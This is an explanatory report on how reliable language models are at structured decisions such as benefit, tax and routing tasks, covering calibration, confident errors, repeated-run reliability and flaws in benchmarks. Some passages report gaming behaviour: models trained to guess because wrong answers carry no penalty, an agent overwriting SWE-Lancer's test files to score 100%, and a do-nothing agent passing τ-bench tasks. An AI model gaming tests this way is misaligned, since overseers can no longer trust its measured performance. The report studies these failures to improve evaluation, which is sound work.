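# How reliable language models are at structured decisions, and how their errors are contained

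## What structured decisions and confident errors are

A structured decision task has a closed set of possible answers and a right answer that a rule, a record or the agreement of experts can settle. A benefits officer must grant or refuse a claim for housing support, and the scheme's regulations, applied to the claimant's income and household, determine which. A tax return could show many different amounts owed, but the tax code and the taxpayer's records allow only one. A company's support desk sends each ticket to the billing, technical, accounts or sales team, and experienced staff would agree on the right team for most tickets.

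Open-ended writing has no such answer key. Two good letters of complaint about the same late train may not share a sentence, and a reader who prefers one can't call the other wrong. The reader can also often spot a weak letter just by reading it. A wrong decision can't be spotted this way, because "refuse" is the same word whether or not the claimant qualified. A language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own, can give equally fluent reasons for either answer.

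Testing a model on a structured decision task requires a reference answer for each case, which is the answer scored as correct. The model may match it, give a wrong answer, or abstain, either by declining to choose or by answering that no listed option is right. A wrong commitment is a definite but wrong answer in a case where the model could have answered correctly or abstained.

Some wrong commitments do no harm, because a system can send doubtful cases to a person before acting on them. A confident error is a wrong commitment whose confidence is high enough for the system to act on it without review. Whether a mistake counts as one therefore depends partly on the confidence threshold the operator sets. If the system acts on anything above 80%, it sends a wrong refusal at 85% confidence directly to the claimant. If the threshold is 90%, a clerk reviews that refusal first. Raising the threshold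 can also cause more needless referrals, which are cases sent to a person even though the model's answer was right.

### The arithmetic of errors and referrals

Take 1,000 invented benefit claims. The system decides 900 of them on its own and refers 100 to staff.

| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided without referral | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Referred to a person | 70 | 30 | 100 |
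| All claims | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Coverage, the share of claims the system decides without referring them, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Selective risk, the share of wrong answers among those 900 claims, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Those 45 wrong answers are the confident errors, and they make up 4.5% of all claims. Of the 100 referrals, 70 were needless and 30 stopped a wrong answer.

Selective risk (5%) and confident errors as a share of all claims (4.5%) are easy to confuse, but one can change without the other. Suppose a more cautious system decides only 500 claims and gets 25 of them wrong. Its selective risk is still 5%, but confident errors fall to 2.5% of all claims, and staff now have 500 files to read instead of 100. Without knowing the coverage, a reader can't tell much from selective risk about how many claimants receive a wrong decision or how much work remains for staff.

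### Where a confidence figure comes from

All of this requires a number that separates the cases the system should decide from those it should refer. The simplest way to get one is to prompt the model to give a percentage with its answer, such as "refuse, 90%". This works with any model that writes text, but the percentage is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often such answers are right. Almeida (2026) argues in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that these percentages tend to be overconfident and inconsistent, though he founded TypeSafe, a company that sells an alternative, so he is not a neutral source.

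A second source of confidence is the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next fragment when it produces text. If the permitted answers are the letters A to D, software can read the probability of each letter and use the highest as the confidence, without asking the model how certain it is.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, but even someone who didn't know that could tell from the different answers that the model was guessing.

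But agreement between runs can mislead. When the same researchers asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten independent trials, so at least one of those wrong answers came up five or more times. Repetition exposes errors that vary from run to run, but an error the model makes every time looks like certainty.

### Decision models

A decision model returns a probability for each listed option and writes no text. TypeSafe launched the first, Jev, in September 2026 and calls this type a System One model. A program sends Jev the case material and questions whose possible answers the developer has defined in advance. TypeSafe's *Introduction* describes three kinds of question. For a "Choice", Jev selects from named options. For a "Score", it rates the case on a rubric, and for a "Noul", it returns a number from 0 to 1 for whether a statement is true. Jev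 evaluates every question separately against the same material. The company advises developers to split any judgement that weighs several factors into narrow questions and combine the results in their own code.

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer, gives the same support ticket to Jev and to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model that writes text. The customer's third payout of the week had failed, and two contractors were waiting to be paid by Friday. Gemini returned four short lines: billing team, reply needed today, customer frustrated, no refund request. Jev gave the same four answers with a number for each: 0.97 for billing, 0.89 for a reply today, 0.66 for "frustrated" and 0.93 for no refund request. A program can route the ticket based on the 0.97 and treat the 0.66 with more care. Gemini's output, at least as prompted here, doesn't show how certain each answer is.

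Almeida's launch post also claims that Jev cannot hallucinate, meaning generate plausible falsehoods. This is true in the narrow sense that a model restricted to four listed teams cannot invent a fifth. It can still pick the wrong team and give it a high probability, which is the failure that matters in a structured decision. The format also doesn't make the model abstain when no option fits. The probabilities cover only the listed options, so the model will still rank one team as most likely for a ticket that belongs to none of them, unless the developer adds a "none of these" option or refers cases in which no option scores well.

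The difference from a text-writing model is also smaller than the marketing suggests, because software can extract option probabilities from some of those models too. TypeSafe's model differs in that it only estimates these probabilities and is trained specifically to do so. Developers can use it for a small part of a larger process. In a refund example in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile of the company, Jev estimates only whether the customer is asking for a refund. A rules engine, which is ordinary code that applies written rules and always gives the same answer for the same input, checks eligibility and applies the refund limit.

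### Calibration

TypeSafe's training goal, according to AI Engineer, is for answers with a probability of 80% to be correct about 80% of the time. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. If p̂ is the probability the model gives a statement and Y = 1 means the statement is true, a calibrated model satisfies P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p for every p. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) uses spam as an example. About 70% of the emails that receive a spam probability of 0.7 should turn out to be spam.

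Expected calibration error compresses the mismatch into one number. The tester sorts answers into groups by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
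| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 5.5 percentage points. An average like this can hide the gap that matters most to an operator. If the system acts only on answers at 95% confidence, the 10-point gap in the middle row does no direct damage, because those cases go to a person. The direct damage comes from the 5-point gap in the top row, where the system acts on five wrong answers out of 50, although 95% confidence implies only two or three.

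Good calibration does not make a model useful, either. If 70% of claimants qualify, a model that gives every claim a 70% chance of qualifying is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. An operator needs probabilities that are calibrated and also high for the cases the model gets right and low for the ones it gets wrong.

Molas's main objection to TypeSafe's promise is that a model's calibration depends on the data it is used on. Two companies may define spam identically but receive different mail. Jev gives both the same probability for the same email and prompt, so 70% of the emails it scores at 0.7 may be spam at one company, but a different share at the other. He recommends treating the outputs as scores that each user must recalibrate on their own labelled examples. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the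 mismatch is in practice. On one public set of banking messages, it was large for some scores. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found that answers at 0.6 to 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

Training can also undo a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, GPT-4's option probabilities matched its accuracy well. Pretraining penalizes a model more when it gave less probability to the text that actually occurred, so if scaling the probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, further training tends to make that change. The later stage of reinforcement learning rewards preferred answers instead, and after it GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy less well.

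### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that both pretraining and later training lead models to commit to wrong answers. Their argument about pretraining starts with the fact that producing a right answer is at least as hard as recognizing one. For questions with one right option out of C and no way to abstain, they prove that a model's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest error rate that models of its kind could reach in sorting an even mix of right and wrong answers. With four options, the multiplier is 1.5. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can't reliably sort right answers from wrong ones for anything the training text didn't cover. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the pretrained model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

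A finished system can still avoid such errors. The same researchers point out that a database of fixed questions joined to a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Why, then, do models still answer when they could abstain, even after further training?

They attribute this to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, an answer with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so abstaining is never the better choice, however doubtful the answer. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests will therefore tune it to guess, much as students learn never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

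The paper proposes adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing tests and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds t. At a target of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and abstaining, which scores 0, is better. Simple arithmetic shows that scoring without a penalty rewards guessing. The paper also argues that scoring is the main reason guessing persists, but this is a claim about how laboratories build their models, and the paper has no experiment that isolates the cause.

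At least one prominent ranking now penalizes guesses. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test of factual knowledge that deducts a point for each wrong answer, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 50%. The firm's *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which launched the test, argues as Kalai and colleagues do that models have an incentive to attempt every question if wrong answers carry no penalty. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave avoiding wrong answers on this test 5% of the weight in its main index of model intelligence. Accuracy on the same test counts for more, at 10%.

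The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it either answered wrongly or declined to answer. In autumn 2026 this rate varied widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, while Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon.

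These rates give wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, so they differ from selective risk, and Astra's 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. For the two Google models, the rates can be converted to selective risk using the published accuracy. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, and 4% of the remaining 52 in every hundred is about two wrong answers, so it attempted roughly half the questions and got about 4% of those wrong. Carbon, the newer model, answered more questions correctly (58%) but also gave more wrong answers, attempting about 63% of the questions and getting about 7% of those wrong. A low rate does not prove ability, since the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* leaderboard in September 2026, 1%, belonged to the very small model MiniCPM5-1B.

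The rate can change a lot from one model to the next. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. That fits the view that developers can train models to guess less. The rate can also rise again. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor scored nine points higher.

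All these figures concern factual questions, which a model must answer from memory. A benefit claim usually comes with the file and the regulations attached, so the model has to read both and apply the regulations to the file. How often a model guesses rather than abstains on obscure facts may therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles claims. For example, a model that readily abstains on trivia may still misread an income threshold and refuse the claim without hesitation.

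## How to measure a model's error rate on a decision task

To measure how often a model would misjudge benefit claims, an office first has to define the permitted answers and the standard for deciding which one is correct. The answers might be "grant", "refuse" and "cannot decide from this file", and the standard would be the scheme's regulations as they stood on a given date. Testers should write both down before they see any of the model's output, because otherwise they may loosen the standard to accept a wrong answer that reads well.

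Each case then needs a reference answer from a source other than the model under test. If the standard is a set of written rules, a program can apply them, as in TaxLab, a tax test described in the next section. If the answer is on record, such as whether a payment arrived, the tester looks it up. For questions of judgement, several experts decide each case separately. The tester can drop the cases they disagree on, but that makes the test easier than the real caseload, so the tester should report how many were dropped.

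If the model also acts on its decisions, the tester has to check what it did. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents (models that act through software tools) on 507 office tasks such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims. After each attempt, their software compared the database records with those that correct handling would leave. An attempt failed if the agent left out a required change or made any other change.

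To show whether a model abstains when it should, a test needs some claims that lack a necessary fact and some that fit none of the listed answers. Li and colleagues left facts out of some customers' opening requests, and a second model playing the customer supplied them only if the agent asked. Other researchers delete the right option from an ordinary multiple-choice question, a method covered in a later section.

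A test can also leave some rules almost untested. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) used two language models to compare 50 airline customer-service tasks with the airline's written policy. It counted a rule as covered if customers in at least three tasks asked for something the rule forbids. Coverage was 31% of the rules according to one model and 46% according to the other, so an agent could score well on this test while misapplying many of the rules. The gap between the two figures also suggests that this method is rough.

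Once the cases are ready, the tester runs each one several times, since the answers can vary. Every run has to start from the same state. If the first run has already paid a refund, the second is no longer testing the same case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual formulas for repeated runs then no longer hold.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose 300 of 1,000 claimants qualify for support. A program that refuses every claim is 70% accurate and never grants one wrongly, but it turns away all 300 people who qualify. A system that refers every claim to staff never wrongly grants or refuses one, but it saves no work.

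*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent could pass some tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test, by doing nothing. In the test, an agent handles customers of an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right outcome is to leave the records alone. An agent that took no action and returned empty replies therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The inactive agent passed only 6% of the shop tasks, where fewer requests were against the rules.

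Testers should report each kind of mistake separately, with wrong grants as a share of the claims that should be refused and wrong refusals as a share of those that should be granted. They should also give separate figures for needless referrals and for cases where the model made a decision although the file was too incomplete to support one. Counting needless referrals takes planning, because the tester must record what the model would have answered in the cases the system sent to staff.

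Separate figures can also show that two models have opposite weaknesses. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, labels its tasks "go", "divert" or "stop" and includes three attempts at each. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on the "stop" tasks and steadier on the "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. Of the 13 agents, 11 got no "divert" task right all three times.

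### How many cases a test needs

A model that makes no errors in 300 test cases may still have a true error rate of about 1%. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is about 5%, so a test with no errors rules out only rates above about 1% with 95% confidence.

After n cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need 3,000 cases without an error. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and states that the tester must fix n in advance and that future cases must resemble the ones in the test. If the mix of claims changes, the tester has to start the count again.

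Only cases in which an error could have happened count towards n. If 60 of the 300 claimants were ineligible, the model had 60 chances to grant a claim wrongly, and a result with no wrong grants is compatible with a wrong-grant rate of about 5%.

For models that make some errors, *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives the standard formula for the number of test cases, n = z² × m(1 − m)/ε², where m is the expected score, ε is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. At an expected accuracy of 80%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 246 cases. Narrowing the margin to 1 point requires 25 times as many, or about 6,150, because the formula squares the margin.

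### Success on every attempt

Running a model on the same case repeatedly shows whether it gets the case right consistently. Researchers usually report this as pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a case succeed. It is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one of them succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep one that works, but not a claimant, who gets only one decision.

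If attempts were independent, pass^k would be the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k. A model that is right 95% of the time would be right on all eight attempts with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. But real attempts at a case share the same difficulties. A model that always gets the same 95 of 100 cases right and the other five wrong has a single-attempt rate of 95% and a pass^8 of 95%. According to *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), repeated runs can also share a prompt template or stored data, and a large gap between the measured figure and the prediction under independence is a reason not to treat the runs as independent.

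Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts. If attempts were independent, it would pass all 20 on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts but passed all 20 on only 17.6% of tasks.

The two models are therefore 9 points apart on a single attempt and 30 points apart when all twenty attempts must succeed. Opus 5 failed at least once on 52% of the tasks and Kimi-K3 on 82%, so Opus 5's failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. Some of the variation came from the test itself, because the simulated customer worded its replies differently from run to run.

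### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), applies the same idea to questions that most people find easy. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Questions in a group need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. They then asked 18 models every question six times, without tools.

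The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The 86% is an estimate based on six runs of each question. For example, if a model answered a question correctly in five of the six runs, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no error, so its pass^4 on that question (the estimated chance of getting it right on all four tries) is one-third.

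GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, scored 97.8% on a single try and 97.5% when all four tries at the same question had to be correct. If the tries were independent, the second score would have been about 91.5%, so the model nearly always repeated itself, whether it was right or wrong. It scored lower on whole groups of similar questions, at 92.4%, because it could answer one question reliably and still miss a close variant. Across the top 12 models, failing one question in a group only weakly predicted failing the others. An office could easily test for this by changing the names in a claim, or the order of its facts, and checking that the decision stays the same.

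Small differences between models on one try became large over sixteen. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the group score, which covers all sixteen. Part of the larger gap came from safety refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures. Without that penalty, Opus 5.5's group score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4%. On a decision task, the tester should report safety refusals separately from wrong answers.

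These percentages don't apply to ordinary work because the researchers chose questions that at least one of their trial models had failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On the groups that used only text, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% for sixteen correct answers. A claim in typed text avoids the picture problem, but a claim on scanned forms may not.

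Repeating the same cases can't replace adding new ones. Astra gave 3,264 answers in the study. If each had come from an independent case, the margin of error on its single-try score would be about 0.5 points. Kelly and colleagues accounted for the overlap within groups and calculated a margin of 1.5 points.

### When the test is wrong

All of these measurements depend on a sound test, and many tests are flawed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks drawn from 168 tests. The share was 13.2% in mathematics but 41.5% in medicine and 38.4% in professional work, which are closer to the decisions discussed here. Software did the auditing, so some of the problems it flagged may not be real.

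Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent tests. They found that seven had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it. Seven had grading that could misjudge the result, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The errors could make scores too high or too low. On SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks no longer worked because websites had changed since its release, which lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 points.

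#### Ambiguous rules

A test can also count a defensible decision as an error because the rule behind it can be read two ways. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's airline policy lets agents compensate certain customers for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", but doesn't say what to do when a customer complains and keeps the booking unchanged. Agents mostly treated the change or cancellation as a condition and withheld compensation. The reference answer granted it, so on two tasks of this kind, three models passed only one run out of 24.

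Cao looked for such clauses by reading the airline and shop policies and asking whether each clause covered the situation, settled borderline cases, was consistent with the other clauses and relied on anything unstated. He found 17 ambiguities. He then examined 1,968 runs, in which GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted 164 tasks four times. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on an ambiguity, and the models succeeded on 37% of attempts at those tasks, compared with 51% at the other airline tasks. None of the 114 shop tasks depended on one, because the shop's software blocked the disputed actions however an agent interpreted the policy.

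Cao argues that the seven ambiguous tasks are not just harder, because difficulty should hurt the strongest model least. GPT-5, the best on the clear tasks, lost 32.4 points on the ambiguous ones, while the other two models lost only about five each. That is suggestive, but GPT-5's score on the ambiguous tasks comes from only 28 runs. The test's later history offers some support. Its maintainers revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven of these, but they left the policy unchanged and gave opposite reference answers to two tasks that depend on the same clause. An office that finds a clause like this in its own rules has to decide what it means, or accept both answers, before it can count either as an error.

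#### Errors under the wrong name

A test can identify wrong answers correctly and still misclassify the errors behind them. In the financial audit task of the FinReason Cup 2026, entrants' systems had to give the figure a company had filed and the figure that accounting relationships implied for each of 680 cases. The grader checked the filed figure first and stopped if it was wrong, so the case counted as an extraction error even if the implied figure was also wrong.

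*How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a contest entry that was an ordinary program applying the three accounting rules behind the contest. It came joint 15th of 23, with 95.3% of cases right against 97.8% for the winners. While studying its errors, Beskorovainyi noticed that one rule, which flags amounts that should not be negative, requires no arithmetic. The "calculated" answer is the filed figure with its sign reversed, as it was in all 110 practice cases under that rule.

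The two joint winners each made 14 errors on this rule. Across the whole test, only three of the first winner's errors and two of the second's were labelled as something other than calculation. So at least 11 of the first winner's 12 calculation errors, and at least 12 of the second's 13, were on cases with nothing to calculate. This assumes that the sign reversal also holds in the final cases, whose answers the organisers have not published.

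Some of these errors may have come from systems that added up figures when they only had to flip a sign. The grader, a language model, may also explain some of them, because whenever it accepts a wrong filed figure, the mistake is counted as a calculation error instead of an extraction error. The organisers had graded one simple program's answers to an earlier set of 680 cases in two ways. Conventional software found 74 extraction errors and 390 calculation errors, while the language model found 27 and 427. The organisers say the model merely recognised equal numbers written differently, but the published totals don't show whether that is right. Either way, a team that took "calculation error" literally and improved its system's arithmetic would have fixed almost nothing.

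### What to look for in a published error rate

A reader who wants to compare an error rate with another, or rely on it for a different system, needs at least these details:

- The exact model version and how much reasoning it could do. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon's group score was 63.1% at low reasoning effort and 80.5% at high.
- The prompt, including whether it allowed the model to abstain.
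- The tools allowed, such as search or a calculator, and any point at which a person could step in.
- The source of the reference answers, and what the testers did with ambiguous cases.
- The number of distinct cases and of repeats per case, and whether a success means one right answer, at least one or all of them.

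## Error rates when the rules are written down

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested how often language models correctly apply rules to facts when given the regulations and a complete file. They gave eight models a piece of legislation and an applicant's details as labelled values, such as age and licence held, and asked whether the applicant met the requirement. The prompt gave no hints about exemptions and asked for a yes or no, with no option to abstain. Each model answered every case three times, and the majority answer counted.

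The 225 cases used four sets of rules. Two are real requirements for British citizenship, on knowledge of life in the UK and on English. The researchers invented the other two, a statute on certifying spacecraft crew and an insurance clause modelled on London wordings for construction projects. Not every model attempted every set.

The three researchers, all from Aethis, compared the models with the Eligibility Module, a rules engine the company developed. They wrote the rules in advance as formal constraints, and the engine checks each applicant's details against them.

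### Exception chains

The spacecraft statute contains an exception chain, in which a rule has an exception and the exception has an exception of its own:

1. Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
2. People aged 60 or over are exempt from this.
3. The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
4. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

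The applicant passes if at least one of these conditions is true: (1) the applicant has the hours and the licence, (2) the applicant is 60 or over and the mission is not orbital, or (3) the applicant has 1,000 hours.

One applicant is 59 and has 1,000 flight hours but no licence. A is false because there is no licence, and B is false because the applicant is a year too young, but D is true, so the applicant should pass. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused this applicant in all three runs and GPT-5-mini did so in two, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. Simpson and colleagues think the models that failed treated the 1,000-hour exemption as if it depended on age.

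Another applicant was 60, had 999 hours and a licence, and was going into orbit. The applicant met the ordinary requirement, so it didn't matter that the orbital mission cancelled the age exemption or that 999 hours was just short of the veterans' exemption. Opus 4.6 still refused the applicant all three times.

The table gives the share of cases each model got wrong. The researchers ran the tests in March 2026 and repeated some of them in April, with 16 extra insurance cases.

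| Model | English requirement, no exception chain (43 cases) | Spacecraft, three-level chain, March (68) | Spacecraft, April (68) | Insurance, five-level chain, March (58) | Insurance, April (74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | – | 3.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 0% | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 10.3% | 1.5% | – | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 8.8% | 11.8% | – | 2.7% |
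| GPT-5-mini | 2.3% | 25.0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | – | – | 20.7% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 51.2% | 54.2% (48 cases) | – | – | – |

Every model tested got all 56 cases right on the fourth set, which was about life in the UK. An eighth model, GPT-5.3, attempted only 11 insurance cases with exception chains and got four wrong. An earlier version of the paper reported eight errors because the test software cut off some replies before the answer and counted them as wrong.

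Exception chains increase some models' error rates, but the depth of the chain alone doesn't explain the differences in the table. In April, Sonnet 4.6 made fewer errors on the five-level insurance clause than on the three-level statute, and GPT-5-nano got half the English cases wrong, though those cases have no exception chain. The percentages also don't predict error rates on ordinary claims, because the researchers wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed.

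*From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the effect of nested exceptions. Models were asked to mark which clause overrides which in 2,290 legal and policy provisions. Performance dropped sharply when exceptions had exceptions of their own, even among provisions of similar length. The models usually found the right words but attached them to the wrong part of the rule. The paper calls the resulting failure "silent scope omission" because the model applies the general rule without the exception and produces an answer that looks compliant.

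#### Errors that repeat

In March, Opus 4.6 failed seven spacecraft cases. Simpson and colleagues ran each case ten more times and got no right answers in 70 attempts. An office that asked the model several times and took the majority answer would have refused all seven applicants. Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not record how confident the models were, so the model committed to wrong answers but may not have been confident in them.

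Opus 4.6 got six more spacecraft cases right in April than in March, although the prompt, the test software and the model's name were unchanged. Chance is an unlikely explanation after 70 failures in a row, and the researchers conclude that the provider changed the model without announcing it. Sonnet 4.6 made eight errors, up from six, which could be chance. An office that relies on a measured error rate would therefore need to repeat the test regularly, even if it never switches models.

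All the errors in March were wrong refusals. The researchers tried to correct this with a prompt that warned Opus 4.6 about exception chains and told it to consider each exemption separately. Wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but wrong grants rose from none to 20, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. For example, the model now passed applicants with 499 flight hours. This was only one prompt, and it added just one error for GPT-5.4.

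### The engine's perfect score

The Eligibility Module got all 225 cases right, but this is almost no evidence of its accuracy, because the reference answers come from the same rule files that the module runs. If a file misstated the law, the module's wrong answer would be marked correct, and a model that read the law correctly would be marked wrong. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as consistency with their rules.

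The models' errors can still be real. Anyone can check the 59-year-old's case against the four lines of the statute, and an immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship cases. The insurance cases are weaker evidence, because their author is not a lawyer and no insurance specialist reviewed them.

In one of 20 harder insurance cases added in April, a contractor on a £200 million project damages sound property to reach a defective part. The clause restores cover for such damage on projects worth at least £100 million, but the engine's rules reject the claim at an earlier step. Three of the four model configurations treated the claim as covered. The researchers count this as a model error and point out that notes in the wording describe the gap in cover. The rule might also be ambiguous, like the ones Cao found in an airline's policy.

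The researchers ran a fairer comparison, using answers from somebody else, on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each text and the engine then applied the rule. This combination was right in 94.8% of cases, compared with 92.6% for Opus 4.7 and 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6 when each decided alone. The engine's lead was only two to three percentage points, and the researchers had picked three of the nine tasks because those tasks suited the engine. On the other six, which they drew at random, the lead over both models was not statistically significant.

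GPT-5.4 scored only 63% on the same cases, but the prompt caused many of its errors. On one task, it answered "yes" almost every time when the prompt included the standard worked examples. Without the examples, its accuracy on that task rose from 54% to 93%.

Outside records can also expose mistakes in the rules themselves. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) compared generated tax rules with TAXSIM, an independently maintained US tax calculator. Three discrepancies surfaced only through that comparison. They would have been missed if the rules and the reference answers had come from the same file, because the two would have agreed.

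### Tax returns

DAPLab, a Columbia University group, released results from its *TaxLab* test in autumn 2026. *TaxLab* also uses a rule system to produce its reference answers, but the rule system is not itself being tested, so this does not bias the comparison in its favor. The system has 3,142 rules on 63 issues in US federal income tax for individuals. Each rule fills in one field on a form and cites an official source. An accountant checked every rule against its source and reviewed all 55 test cases, which describe invented taxpayers in tax year 2025.

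The model starts with some of the taxpayer's facts, official guidance, an empty workbook for the return and tools for editing it. A simulated taxpayer has the remaining facts but answers only the specific question asked. To complete the return, the model has to identify what is missing and ask for it. The model has 30 minutes per case.

DAPLab tested nine models. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of getting every checked field in a return right, at 64.0%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate on the return's final outcome, at 81.8%, and on individual fields, at 91.9%.

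No model got every field right on more than 64.0% of returns, so Fable 5.1 must have reached the right outcome with one or more wrong fields in at least about 18% of cases. This can happen when, for example, the model miscalculates a deduction that the taxpayer does not claim. Checking only the tax owed would miss such errors, which could change the result for another taxpayer.

With only 55 cases, the margin of error on the 64.0% figure is about 13 percentage points, so small differences between the leading models could be due to chance. Access to the official guidance raised GPT-6 Astra's share of fully correct returns by 7.3 percentage points, or four returns.

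The stronger models' errors cluster in a few tax issues, while weaker models' errors are spread across more of them. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses was 5.2 times its average. Taxpayers can deduct only the part of these expenses that exceeds a percentage of their income, so a mistake about income can make the deduction wrong, but DAPLab's results don't establish that this was the cause. In an earlier project page, *TaxBench* (2026), DAPLab planned to separate errors in choosing rules, noticing missing information and calculating. The results so far group errors by tax issue instead, so it isn't clear how many came from a model failing to ask a question.

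Language models seem to be worse at choosing the right corporate tax rules than at doing the calculations. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests agents on research questions about US corporate tax. The best score on calculations was 88%, but no model scored above 74% on identifying the applicable rules and rulings, or on preparing forms and filings. Fable 5.1 had the best overall score, at 78%.

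#### An older tax test

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) gave four models all the information needed for 51 fairly simple tax returns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right in 32% of attempts. It got 81% of lines right overall, but an early mistake in a return often made later lines wrong too.

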